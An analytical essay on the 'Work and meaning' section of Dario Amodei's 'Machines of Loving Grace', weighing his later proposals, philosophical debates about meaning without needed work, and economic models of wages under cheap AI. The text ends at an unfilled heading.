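# Work, Meaning and the Economy in Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace"

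## What the section argues, and what Amodei has added since

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on how the world might look if advanced AI goes well. It covers five topics: biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and "Work and meaning". The last section, roughly a thousand words long, is about how people would find meaning and what they would live on once machines do most work better than people can.

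According to his website, Amodei earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton and later led development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. In the essay, he claims professional experience in biology and neuroscience, calls himself an informed amateur in economic development, and describes everything in it as guesswork that he hopes is educated. He also runs a company that sells AI, which is relevant when judging the remedies he proposes.

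In the essay, Amodei describes, but does not predict, what the world would be like if everything went right and the dangers that Anthropic studies did not derail it. He also assumes the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct robots and laboratory equipment. Its owners could run millions of copies, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, which is why he calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought this could come as early as 2026, but the essay is about the five to ten years after it arrives, whenever that is.

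"Work and meaning" also assumes that things have gone well in the first four areas, so that disease and poverty have receded, inequality has shrunk, and liberal democracy has become the dominant form of government. Amodei imagines an objector who grants all this and asks how humans will have meaning if AIs do everything, and how they will survive economically.

### The argument in order

Amodei considers this question harder than the ones before it because its answer is harder to predict, though he is not necessarily more pessimistic about it. The answer depends on how a whole society organizes itself, and societies tend to settle such things slowly and without central direction. He says the section is short because he lacks clear answers, so a critic who complains that he never describes a working post-AI economy is pointing out a gap he has already admitted.

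Amodei finds the economic question more difficult than the one about meaning. He defines it narrowly, as the possibility that most or all people could contribute nothing of significance to a sufficiently advanced economy. He separates this from inequality, especially unequal access to new technology, which he treats under economic development. The two problems are distinct because most people in a country could have no work to sell even if every citizen had the same access to AI.

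Amodei argues that people can find meaning in activities at which an AI would beat them, mostly because meaning comes from relationships and projects they care about, and doesn't depend on paid work. In the short term, people also keep their economic role, because AI leaves gaps in most jobs and comparative advantage gives humans something to trade. In the long run, he argues, AI becomes so capable and cheap that these reasons no longer hold, and the present economic system stops making sense. Society will then need a new arrangement, which nobody has yet envisioned well. He sees reason to expect that civilization can find one, because it has come through large economic shifts before, but exploitative outcomes are possible and people will have to fight to prevent them.

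The short-term step depends on comparative advantage. A producer has an *absolute advantage* in something if it can make more of it than another producer with the same input. *Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative a producer gives up by using its time or computing power in a particular way. A producer has a *comparative advantage* where its opportunity cost is lower than the other's, even if it is worse in absolute terms. Suppose that in one hour an AI system can draft 60 contracts or 20 lesson plans, and a teacher can draft 2 contracts or 1 lesson plan. The AI system has the absolute advantage in both. But it gives up 3 contracts for each lesson plan, while the teacher gives up only 2, so the teacher has the comparative advantage in lesson plans. Total output rises if the teacher writes lesson plans while the AI system shifts toward contracts. This does not determine what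 the teacher earns. The AI system can draft a lesson plan in three minutes, so a buyer with access to it has no reason to pay more for the teacher's hour than the price of three minutes of computing.

### What the two historical analogies can support

Amodei appeals to history twice. He suggests that hunter-gatherers might have imagined that life is meaningless without hunting and its rituals, and would have thought our well-fed technological society had no purpose. They might also not have understood what useful function people could serve in it. Later, he says that the present economic setup will stop making sense, and points out that civilization has already moved from hunting and gathering to farming, then to feudalism, and then to industry.

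The hunter-gatherer comparison works fairly well as an argument about the limits of imagination. If people in one way of life are bad at picturing purpose in another, then our trouble picturing purpose after powerful AI is only weak evidence that it will be missing. This lowers confidence in gloomy forecasts but doesn't support cheerful ones, because people could fail to foresee a bad future as easily as a good one. The comparison is also conjecture, since Amodei cites no evidence about what actual hunter-gatherers thought.

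It also leaves out what replaced the hunt. The hunters' descendants became farmers, smiths, nurses and clerks, and other people depended on their work. They lost one useful function and found another, but after powerful AI there may be none for most people to find. Amodei thinks purpose would survive even that, and he may be right. To support this from history, though, he would need examples of people who lost their usefulness and kept their sense of purpose, and hunters who took up farming were still useful.

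Past economic shifts show that no economic system is permanent and that people have built new ones without a plan. But a civilization can survive such a shift and still leave many people badly off. Amodei lists feudalism among the changes that civilization "successfully navigated", yet for much of the population it meant compulsory labor on a lord's land. The earlier changes also took many generations, while the essay covers a decade at most.

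A more serious problem is that human labor remained necessary through all these changes. Landowners needed people to plow and harvest, and mill owners needed workers to tend the machines. Workers who could withhold their labor had bargaining power, and even a ruler who cared nothing for their welfare had a reason to keep them alive and fit to work. Amodei assumes that human labor will stop being necessary in the long run. All the recoveries he cites happened while it was still needed, so they are weak evidence of what happens when it isn't.

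By January 2026 Amodei was making much of this objection himself. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his companion essay on the risks of AI, traces the mechanization of farming. Better plows made farmers more productive and raised their wages. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole parts of the job, while farmers did more of what remained; with 90% of the work mechanized, a farmer can do ten times as much of the other 10%. Amodei invokes the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper production raises demand so much that producers use more of an input (in this case labor) instead of less. Finally, combine harvesters took over nearly all the work, and farm employment collapsed. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and the figure is now in the low single digits. The displaced workers found other jobs because people could still do many things that machines couldn't.

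Amodei would "bet pretty strongly" against a repeat. He argues that earlier machines covered only a small part of the range of human abilities, whereas AI increasingly matches human cognitive abilities in general and so would also be good at whatever new jobs appear. AI also improves faster than people can retrain. It seems to overtake weaker performers before stronger ones in many fields at once, so it could displace people of lower cognitive ability, who cannot escape by changing trades. Where AI still falls short and humans fill the gap, developers collect examples of its shortcomings and train the next model on them.

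In "Work and meaning," Amodei assumes good government and then asks about work. In the January 2026 essay, he writes that democracy ultimately rests on the economy needing the population, and that the social contract may stop working once people lose that leverage. If he is right, the loss of work could undo the good government he assumed in 2024, so the question of work cannot be left until good government is secured.

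The analogy with past shifts could still hold if human labor never becomes unnecessary. *What will remain for people to do* argues that even if AI could do every economically useful task more productively, paid work would remain where people hold a comparative advantage, where customers prefer a human, and where a decision seems to demand a human's moral judgment. The break with history would then be smaller than Amodei supposes. But the paper's answer to how much work would remain is "not 'none at all'", while past transitions were tolerable because there was work for nearly everyone.

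### The proposals of 2026

In 2024 Amodei named a few possible arrangements for the long run, including a large universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone, regardless of work or need), and said he hoped to write more. His writing since then deals mainly with the transition. He had publicly warned of heavy losses in entry-level office jobs before publishing *The Adolescence of Technology*, which offers five proposals for responding to them.

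He starts with the lack of detailed, frequent government data on which firms adopt AI and what happens to their workers. To fill part of that gap, Anthropic publishes an Economic Index of how customers use its models. Next, he says AI companies can steer their business customers toward "innovation" (doing more with the same number of people) and away from doing the same with fewer. Employers can reassign staff whose tasks disappear, and in a very rich economy might go on paying them long after they stop producing anything of economic value. He also thinks wealthy individuals should give more; Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. Lastly, he argues that private action will not be enough for a problem this large, so governments should tax progressively, either across the board or with a levy aimed at AI companies. His practical argument to billionaires who dislike the idea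 is that if they do not back a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

These proposals differ a good deal in strength. Amodei concedes that the market will inevitably produce cost-cutting as well as innovation, so steering customers can only delay some layoffs. Continued pay for idle employees would help people who already have a prosperous employer. It would do nothing for graduates whom no firm ever hired, and entry-level workers are the group he has warned about most. Taxation is the only measure that could in principle reach everybody. In 2024 he treated inequality and the loss of any economic role as separate problems, but here the lack of jobs causes the inequality that the tax must correct. He describes all five measures as ways to buy time, in the hope that AI will by then help to redesign markets so that they work for everyone.

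Amodei's public emphasis has moved back and forth. Fortune (2026) reported in July that in May 2026 he was again explaining how the last 10% of a job can expand until it is all that people do. In June he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he sees a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss, perhaps intrinsic to a technology that replicates human cognition so broadly. The essay repeats his call for better measurement and adds more specific tools.

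One of them is wage insurance. If a worker loses a job that paid $80,000 and takes another at $55,000, the scheme pays the $25,000 difference, so that workers lose less income when they start a new career. Another is a tax incentive for employers who keep their staff. Anthropic had circulated the reasoning behind a related reform in an earlier collection of policy ideas. In it, Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center argues that the tax code favors spending on AI over spending on training, because American firms can deduct the full cost of AI systems at once but face numerous restrictions when they deduct the cost of training workers. Amodei accepts that such measures would have costs and inefficiencies, and expects productivity gains from AI to offset them.

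If demand for labor falls permanently, Amodei would turn to long-term income support. He suggests a basic income, which governments could finance by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, and universal capital accounts, which would give each person investments of their own and so a claim on profits as well as a monthly payment. He now calls the need for meaning, purpose and agency "ultimately more important" than the need for income, which is consistent with his 2024 view that the economic question is the harder one. But he offers no specific proposal for meeting the need for meaning, because he thinks policy cannot address it directly and can only give society time to work it out.

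Anthropic's page, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, presents an Economic Policy Framework for the United States. According to Brookings, Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to publish such a document. The framework ties its measures to the unemployment rate. At around 5%, it recommends training grants, wage insurance, looser occupational licensing, incentives for firms that retain workers, and wider use of existing capital accounts, which can currently hold only index funds and not a stake in AI companies. At 10%, it prioritizes more generous unemployment insurance, with relief for basic needs and support for the hardest-hit sectors, and says government might also pay firms to displace workers gradually. For unprecedented unemployment, Anthropic mentions basic income, sovereign wealth funds and ways of sharing equity, but says it is less certain of the right answers.

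US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, according to Fortune, less than a percentage point below the threshold for the mildest scenario. Gizmodo notes that the rate last rose to about 10% in 2009, and before that in 1983, and that it reached 25% in 1933. The framework therefore gives the most detail on conditions the country has already recovered from, and the least detail on the one that "Work and meaning" raised, an economy with no use for most people's labor. The unemployment rate is also an imperfect trigger because it leaves out people who have given up looking for work. Anthropic itself warns that workers may keep their jobs while pay, security and quality decline, so it wants governments to watch wages, participation and labor's share of national income too.

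Anthropic attached $350 million to the framework, with $200 million for research trials and evaluations of public policies and $150 million for a national fellowship program for people early in their careers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that there were few details about the research money. The company says it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends, including some that private firms do not usually pay for. It also says that voluntary action by companies is no substitute for a government response that binds them all.

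## Philosophical arguments about meaning without needed work

Amodei spends less than a page of the 2024 essay arguing that people would still find meaning, and he makes four claims. First, an activity doesn't become meaningless because an AI could do it better, since most people already aren't the best in the world at anything and rarely mind. Second, people enjoy many things with no economic value, and his examples are video games, swimming, cycling up a mountain and talking to friends. Third, meaning comes mostly from relationships. Fourth, people who want accomplishment could still spend years on something very difficult, as they do now when they start a research project, try to become an actor or found a company, even if nobody paid them for it.

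### Outperformed or unneeded

Most people do accept not being the best. A middling piano teacher doesn't despair that better ones exist. But her pupils still need her, because the better teachers are busy, expensive or in another city. Powerful AI would change that, because its owners could run as many copies as there are pupils. She would then be unneeded as well as outperformed. Someone can also be unneeded without being outperformed, like the world's best maker of a tool that nobody uses any more.

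Amodei partly acknowledges this in a passage that the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes with approval. He grants that people today "can still contribute through comparative advantage" and may draw meaning from the economic value they produce. The people who don't mind being second-best therefore still have something to contribute, and their calm is poor evidence of how they would feel if they had nothing to contribute. The blogger is also untroubled because of a belief Amodei can't share, that some tasks will always suit humans best. Some people would still be needed despite being outperformed, for the reasons given in *What will remain for people to do*, but everyone else remains the hard case.

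In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), the philosopher Harvey Lederman asks whether automation would mean an irreparable loss of value in human life. He quotes reassurances from AI leaders, including Amodei, but feels the dread himself. His first example is discovery. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911, and Robert Falcon Scott arrived a month later, "without the reward of priority". Only one expedition could be first. Likewise, if machines make all the discoveries, a life devoted to discovery is no longer possible for humans. If discovery is valuable in its own right, that loss is irreparable.

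Lederman came to reject the last premise. If we learned that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life any worse, because what mattered was the suffering he ended. The example shows that being first is not what counts, but it is less comforting to a scientist who works alongside powerful AI. The aliens kept their penicillin to themselves, whereas an AI that finds a drug first can also deliver it, which would leave the scientist with nobody to save.

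The more serious loss is needed work. Lederman holds that meeting other people's significant needs is good in itself for the person who does it, and that a "post-instrumental" world, in which machines meet all the important needs, would lose this good. He thinks everyone should accept this, but he disputes the "hardline" view that such a world would be worse than ours overall. The young Karl Marx would have taken the hardline view, since he wrote in his 1844 notebooks that people fully realize their nature only by producing for one another. Against this view, Lederman points out that most work is bad. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice" that resonated with overworked young Chinese. Lederman also finds it narcissistic to regret the end of disease and hunger because it takes away one's chance to be a hero, and he expects love,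 friendship and new kinds of art to more than make up for what is lost.

The charge of narcissism is decisive against anyone who would keep people ill so that doctors have patients, but a doctor can fully welcome the end of disease and still find that her days have lost their point. Luo wanted a job that left him time for himself and couldn't find one, so his complaint is about the terms of work rather than about being useful. Lederman's argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that other goods would compensate for the loss. This relies on readers weighing the goods as he does, and someone who cares above all about contributing may not accept a trip to Mars in exchange.

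Lederman acknowledges that giving up needed work for a better future would be painful. He compares it to the loss of the local dialects in Val Camonica, the Alpine valley where his in-laws live. The dialects have separate words for boiled chestnuts and chestnuts dried on a grate, but young people no longer speak them. Older people grieve this loss without wanting to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. Lederman thinks his own grief about work is similar, and reasonable even if the future is better.

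In *Does meaning require authorship?*, Théophile Gervet raises the problem that many people want to bring about results, not just enjoy them. A teacher wants to shape the next generation, and a founder wants to build something people need. Gervet fears that what people do will stop mattering and that they will only watch history happen. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, likewise traces public fear of AI to a loss of agency and purpose that medical breakthroughs would not restore.

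Lederman's essay contains a good answer to the obvious objection that hardly anyone is an author of history now. He calls his own research a backwater, yet he understands enough of what the leading people are doing to feel part of a joint effort. He fears that the work of superintelligent machines would be as alien to him as ours is to a cockroach. A great many people who aren't important themselves have this modest share in something larger, and they could lose it.

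In January 2026 Amodei described a related worry. He imagined people "puppeted" by AI systems that tell them what to do and say at every moment, so that they lead good lives of a sort, but without freedom or "any pride of accomplishment". One remedy he mentions is making sure that models serve their users' long-term interests. That might protect a person's control over her own life, but it wouldn't make anything outside her life depend on her.

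### Leisure beside a job, and instead of one

In an April 2026 review of Amodei's essay, Jacob Brazeal asked whether the hobbies people enjoy alongside a job show anything about life without one. They probably show little. A Sunday bike ride is partly a rest from the week's work, and the job pays for the bicycle and gives the cyclist an answer when strangers ask what she does. Amodei is an extreme case, since he fits swimming around running a leading AI company.

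Economic value is also an awkward test of whether an activity is needed. Amodei lists talking to friends alongside playing video games as activities that don't produce economic value, but a friend may badly need the conversation, while nobody needs the game. Of the two, the conversation sounds more like a source of meaning, and it is also the one that is still useful.

Lederman thinks that activities nobody needs can provide more meaning than this suggests. He draws on Bernard Suits, a Canadian philosopher who described games as "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles", but prefers the term "artificial projects" because it covers marathons and polar expeditions as well as bridge. He thinks Amodei relies on the same idea without naming it. In a comment on the essay, a reader named Jason Polak objected that most people can't find real meaning in such things. Lederman replied that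 academics, who love their jobs, are if anything worse at it than others. Another reader, Hyman Rosen, who had been retired for over four years, wrote that he watches films, plays video games, doesn't look for meaning and is happy. His comment is better evidence that people can be content without work than that they would still have meaning, as Amodei claims. One could argue that contentment is enough, but that is a different claim and would need its own defense.

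Lucas Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, criticizes the general form of Amodei's reasoning, which he calls the Other Sources of Meaning Objection. According to this objection, the loss of paid work is no great threat to meaning because people can find meaning elsewhere. Scripter grants that the link between work and meaning is contingent and that people in a mature post-work society might live perfectly meaningful lives. He focuses on the transition, when some people have lost their roles and many others still have theirs.

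Scripter also argues that where a job counts as proof of being a respectable adult, losing it damages a person's standing, however many hobbies are available. The blogger candide-guevara (2025) had already complained in *thoughts on machines of loving grace* that Amodei treats society as a collection of loosely coupled pieces, and Scripter makes that complaint somewhat more concrete.

On what Scripter calls "thick" theories, an activity gives meaning to a person's life through a relation to it that she has built up over years. The activity may be part of an identity under which she values herself, or it may be what Bernard Williams called a ground project, an undertaking tied to her reasons for going on living. A trucker who has made life on the road his identity can't transfer that attachment to watercolors just because painting is worthwhile. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem.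 A source of meaning can exist but be out of a particular person's reach, and the habits that gave her access to one source may even block her from another. AI could make the problem worse by causing the loss suddenly (a "meaning whack") and by removing a whole kind of role at once (a "meaning wipe"), so that a displaced designer can't simply look for another design job. A basic income would replace the designer's pay but wouldn't restore the meaning she lost.

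The argument depends on the thick theory. If meaning were only a matter of how much good a person does, she would lose nothing by switching to an equally beneficial activity. But the theory fits ordinary experience. Few people would console a widower by telling him there are other women. Scripter adapts a philosophical account of grief for the dead to the loss of careers. He also draws a modest conclusion, that people can form new identities, but some will do so slowly and others never will.

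Amodei's most direct reply to these arguments is in his January 2026 essay. He calls purpose "a matter of attitude" and writes, "We simply need to break the link" between producing economic value and self-worth. If Scripter is right that people can't change such commitments at will, "simply" is the wrong word. Self-worth also depends partly on other people. An accountant may decide after a layoff that her salary never measured her worth, but her neighbors may still think it did. Amodei does say that society has to make this transition and might handle it badly, so he accepts the risk Scripter describes, but he doesn't say how to reduce it. His reply also doesn't address the problem of being unneeded, since a person who cares nothing for economic value can still want to be of use to someone.

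### Accomplishment when the answer is already there

Amodei's claim about long, difficult projects seems more convincing when an AI could do the task better than when an AI has already done it and will share the result. A climber wants to reach the summit by climbing, so helicopters don't spoil the climb. A researcher usually wants the answer, and once it is public she can only work toward it as an exercise. A founder needs customers who prefer her product to one that AI makes better and more cheaply, and without them she is only pretending to run a company. Acting falls in between, since audiences may still want to watch human actors.

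Amodei's own writing is a more promising example. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a Bloomberg interview with Emily Chang, he said that he doesn't yet put text written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, directly into his essays, although he expects it to become the better writer. Half the reason he writes them himself is to clarify his own thinking, and he would lose that benefit if Claude wrote the whole essay. The process therefore has a value that no finished essay can replace. But he said he wants clear thoughts so that he knows what to do next, and someone without a company to run or other decisions to make would have less reason to write.

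In June 2026 he also pointed to chess, Go and mountaineering, which are good answers to the fear of being outperformed. Lederman notes that chess has never been more popular, more than twenty years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov. Computers have still affected top players. *What if Everything Goes Right?* (Charles Burke, 2026) describes professional chess as having become largely the art of imitating an engine. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to a Google program in 2016, later retired because there was now "an entity that cannot be defeated". The larger difficulty is that nobody ever depended on a chess move as a patient depends on a nurse. Chess had no usefulness of that kind to lose, so its survival is a poor guide to what would happen to nursing.

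Mathematics is a better test, and that test has already begun. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and Burke reports that it caused a crisis among mathematicians. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers open since 1859, followed in November. People who spent years on either problem can no longer be the first to solve it, but anyone can still try to understand the solutions. Lederman thinks that understanding some truths is good in itself, whoever found them first. He reads the Fields medalist Akshay Venkatesh as suggesting that mathematics might become more about human understanding than about getting answers.

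On that view, mathematicians are fortunate to have just gained knowledge they did not have to produce. Lederman admits that this thought gives him little comfort, because he trained to produce knowledge, not just to acquire it. Students who grow up with the new aim may miss nothing, but their teachers lose what they built their lives around, which is the pattern Scripter describes. Mathematics is also unusually lucky because people will study a beautiful proof for its own sake, which they won't do with the product of routine work such as a tax return.

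### Living on relationships

Amodei's appeal to relationships is his strongest argument, because people who love someone want that particular person. A girl who looks for her father in the audience at a school play doesn't want a more attentive substitute, so no one can outperform him at being there. But much of what people do for those they love is practical help, and a machine may be better at helping. Lederman discusses a suggestion from Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) that a robot that never loses patience could raise a child better than a parent who sometimes snaps, so a loving parent ought to stand aside. Lederman isn't convinced. He says that the needs involved are often small, and that the value of helping each other might outweigh doing it worse. In January 2026, while discussing jobs, Amodei offered some evidence for Bostrom's side. He wrote that many people find it easier to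 talk to AI about personal problems than to a therapist, and that during a difficult pregnancy his sister found Claude had a better bedside manner than the people treating her. People who confide in a machine may confide less in their friends.

Clara Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* (2026), believes relationships could replace work as a source of meaning, and she fears that outcome. She argues that people have mostly lived without thinking of work as a source of meaning, so she looks at societies in which status came from connections. At the Versailles of Louis XIV, the duc de Saint-Simon spent much of his life on disputes such as whether magistrates could wear certain headgear in front of dukes. The upper-class women Susan Ostrander studied in a Midwestern American city in the 1980s were far better company, but they all belonged to the same exclusive clubs and took care to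 keep their circle in order. Herbert Gans, who lived among working-class Italian Americans in Boston's West End in 1957 and 1958, found warm, close groups of relatives and old friends, but a boy in these groups could be bullied mercilessly for doing too well at school.

Collier argues that everyone needs the respect of their peers, and that modern work lets people earn it for what they do. When respect depends on belonging to a group, she says, members start to police who belongs and how they behave. She also draws on Adam Smith, who thought that friendship became freer once people no longer depended on their connections for a living.

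None of Collier's cases isolates the absence of work. Versailles had a king with favors to hand out. The West Enders had jobs, though they didn't think much about them, and those who wanted a different life had already left. Collier says our society would start from a saner place. It could perhaps also learn to respect people for skill at things nobody needs, such as climbing or playing the cello. Ostrander's women give some reason to doubt that. They had the money and time for any hobby they liked, and they spent much of that time raising funds for operas and hospitals, often without much idea whether it helped. One of them, Mrs. Holt, told Ostrander, "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying." Ostrander thinks they volunteered partly to mark themselves off from other classes, so their volunteering isn't pure evidence of a wish to be needed. But they could have lived much as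 Amodei imagines, and they looked for something that at least resembled a job.

### What argument can settle

Philosophy can more or less settle the conceptual part of this dispute. If a machine is better than a person at everything in that person's life, it does not follow that the life has lost its meaning. Nor does the fact that people can bear being second-best show that they can bear being unneeded. One can also consistently believe that a world without needed work would be better overall but would lack something good that ours has.

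Whether life without needed work would be better depends partly on how much being useful matters compared with health, love and free time. Argument can make a person's answer more consistent, but people who reason equally well may still disagree. The rest depends on how people would react to no longer being useful. Amodei now ranks purpose and agency above income, so it matters a good deal how many would react as Hyman Rosen did to retirement, and how many as Lee Sedol did to defeat.

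## Economic theory on wages and income when AI is cheap

Even people who could live happily without being needed would still need an income. In the 2024 essay, Amodei expects wages to provide it for a while. He argues that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the other 10%, get far more done, and earn more. Amodei returned to this argument in May 2026, and the economist Joshua Gans starts from that version in *The Last Ten Per Cent* and examines when it would be true.

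### The last 10% of a job

Suppose a contract takes a lawyer ten hours, and AI takes over nine of them. The lawyer can now finish ten contracts in the time one used to take, so lawyers work the same total hours if clients want ten times as many contracts. If demand only triples, they work 30% as many hours as before. Amodei's appeal to the Jevons paradox requires demand to grow more than tenfold, so that lawyers work more hours in total.

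How much demand grows depends largely on price. Suppose the AI costs nothing to run and law firms pass on the whole saving, so that a contract costs a tenth of what it did. Demand then grows tenfold only if clients spend as much on contracts in total as before. This is a price elasticity of 1, where elasticity measures how strongly sales respond to price. If demand only triples, the elasticity is about 0.5. If the AI's nine hours of work instead cost a fifth of the contract's old price, the contract still costs 30% of what it did, and the elasticity has to be nearly 2 to keep every lawyer busy. Some markets may respond that strongly, but few families would buy ten times as many wills because they were cheaper.

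The requirement also gets harder to meet as AI improves. In January 2026 Amodei imagined a machine that makes widgets while people only load the raw material. Loading takes 1% of the old effort, so the same workers can make a hundred times as many widgets, but there must be buyers for them all. Once AI does the whole job, more demand doesn't help the workers, because there is no task left for them. They could still move to other trades, as farmers did, but Amodei expects AI to be good at those jobs too.

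Gans adds that the outcome depends on which 10% is left. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents can spend more time on strategy, which improves the service and may attract clients even without a lower price. Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify for it and those who do may earn more. If AI takes over the most expert part of a job, more people can do the rest, and wages may fall while employment rises. So even if workers become more productive, as Amodei expects, most of them may not benefit as he predicts.

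### What people can charge when AI is better at everything

When AI can do the last 10% too, people have to rely on comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can either earn $1,000 designing chips or edit 10 reports, while a person can edit one report. Each report the AI edits costs its owner $100 in lost design work. The owner will pay a person up to $100 for an edit, so the person can earn up to $100 an hour despite being a tenth as fast. Competition among human editors may push the wage well below that.

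Now suppose computing becomes so abundant that the owners run out of design work worth $1,000 an hour, and an extra AI-hour earns only $20. An AI edit then costs $2, so the person can earn at most $2 an hour, even though they are no worse at editing than before. That may be less than a subsistence wage, the lowest wage a worker can live on. If it costs the owner $3 to find the person, explain the job and check the result, the owner won't hand over the report even if the person works for free.

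More generally, the person's highest possible hourly wage is *h* × (*V*/*a* − *t*), where *V* is what an extra hour of AI time earns elsewhere, *a* and *h* are the numbers of reports the AI and the person edit per hour, and *t* is the cost per report of dealing with the person. Most of the dispute about comparative advantage concerns what happens to *V*/*a*, the cost of having AI edit a report.

Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that this cost could stay high. He published the post on his blog Noahpinion in 2024 and republished it two years later with clarifications. AI needs computing power and people don't, and the supply of computing is always finite. In his example, a certain amount of computing produces $1,000 of value in an hour of medical work, while a human doctor produces $200. The same computing would produce $2,000 in an hour of electrical engineering,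 so it makes sense to use it there and leave the patient to the human doctor. Many readers replied that he had underestimated how cheap computing would become. Smith answers that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI, so the opportunity cost of using it for minor work keeps rising "without limit".

He is right that the opportunity cost never reaches zero while computing has any other valuable use, but that doesn't mean it keeps rising. The ceiling on the human doctor's pay depends on the most valuable job that AI doesn't yet have enough computing to do, which may be worth far less than the best job it already does. Once there is enough computing for all the engineering that is worth $2,000 an hour, the next hour goes to medicine. The ceiling rises if demand for AI's work grows faster than the supply of computing and falls if it grows more slowly, and the principle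 of comparative advantage doesn't determine which will happen.

The average price that customers of the payments company Ramp paid for a million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) fell from about $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 by September, according to Ramp figures reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*. Usage grew over the same period. But businesses were also moving to cheaper models, so the drop doesn't measure the value of computing itself.

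Smith himself raises a more serious objection. People need energy and land, unlike computing, and if the owners of AI bid up the price of both, people could become destitute while still having work. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, and their numbers still collapsed when motor vehicles arrived, because stables took up scarce city land and horses took up human time. Smith doubts this will happen to people, partly because energy isn't the main obstacle to making more chips. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, although energy prices have changed little. He also expects governments to intervene, and in 2026 he says his post can be read as a case for laws that stop data centers from taking too much of the energy and land people need.

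On the blog Second Thoughts, a critic of Smith replies that if people can afford energy only because the law reserves some for them, they depend on policy, not on comparative advantage. This seems correct, and the critic later reported that he and Smith had reached "a meeting of the minds". Readers discussing *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, came to a similar view. One of them knew of nobody who disputed the mathematical point that comparative advantage can guarantee people work without guaranteeing them enough to eat. That reader thought the practical question was how cheap and scalable AI becomes.

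Amodei never expected comparative advantage to protect people forever, and by January 2026 he had listed it among the reassurances he doesn't trust. If AI is thousands of times more productive than people, he writes, even tiny transaction costs could make trading with people pointless, and their wages might be very low even if trade continued. Both effects appear in the editing example, but higher productivity alone wouldn't produce them. If an AI could edit 10,000 reports an hour but was so scarce that an hour of its time earned $1 million, each edit would still cost $100. His conclusion therefore requires AI to be plentiful as well as capable. He has a reason to believe it, since he expects millions of copies, but he should have answered Smith's scarcity argument more fully.

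### Work reserved for people, and wages in formal models

The economist Daniel Susskind describes three limits on automation in *What will remain for people to do*, but only comparative advantage depends on what AI costs. Robots can already fold laundry more productively than people, but a cleaner costs less, so the cleaner keeps the job. As with the editor, the cost of the machine limits what the cleaner can charge, so a cheaper robot would lower the cleaner's pay.

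The ceiling doesn't apply where people prefer a human for beauty, achievement or empathy, or want a human to make a moral decision. A cheap robot pianist doesn't cap a concert pianist's fee if the audience has come to hear a person. But these workers can earn only what their customers can afford to pay. If most other wages disappeared, pianists and carers would depend on customers who own AI or live on public payments. Amodei says he is less certain about the human touch than about the other objections, but he doubts it could provide work for "nearly everyone in the labor market".

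Smith summarizes *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh that models what happens to wages as AI becomes able to do everything. As long as a few tasks still need people, human labor complements the machines, and wages can grow enormously. When machines take over the last task, labor abruptly becomes a poor substitute for them, and wages fall a long way, though not to zero. The model extends Amodei's 90/10 argument to the point where no tasks need people. It also implies that rising wages over the next few years would be weak evidence against a later collapse.

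The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has a more optimistic model, which Fortune (2026) reported on in April. In his model, computing is scarce, and a person's skill is worth what the computing needed to replicate it could earn elsewhere. Computing may go first to work that future progress depends on, such as fusion energy or defense against asteroids, and leave people many jobs that aren't worth automating. Restrepo concludes that labor's relative role would shrink, but that average wages would be higher than before if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources.

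That seems to conflict with the editor on $2 an hour, but $2 buys more if AI has also made food and housing cheaper. Wages could hold up on average because, if trading with AI's owners made workers as a group worse off, they could trade only with one another and keep the economy they have now. But they would need farmland, buildings and electricity to do that, and they couldn't if AI's owners outbid them for these. Restrepo's condition about scarce resources therefore rules out this danger, which killed off the horses. Even if the average wage rises, an editor can lose more than a nurse gains.

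Labor's share of income can shrink even if nobody takes a pay cut. Suppose one unit of computing can do as much work as the entire human workforce, and the world has 99 units. If people and computing earn the same for the same work, labor receives 1% of all income. With 9,999 units, it receives 0.01%.

Models like these assume that markets work, that contracts and property rights hold, and usually that wages adjust until everyone who wants a job has one. They can't predict how much computing the world will build or whether a displaced worker can get by until prices settle. They also take ownership of the computing as given, although it determines who gets the other 99%.

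Anthropic published its own economic model in September 2026. Nolan reports that in the model's most extreme scenario, AI does nearly all knowledge work with almost no human help, the economy grows by 15% a year, and unemployment rises well above the level of a typical recession. The model calculates output from the supply side alone, so it leaves out the fall in spending when people lose their incomes. It also omits policy responses. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas doubt that growth will reach double digits in the next decade. They point out that becoming ten times richer in 15 years takes growth of 16.6% a year, which would make the world a hundred times richer in 30 years. If they are right that growth will be slower, governments will have more time to prepare but less new wealth to share.

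### Income without wages

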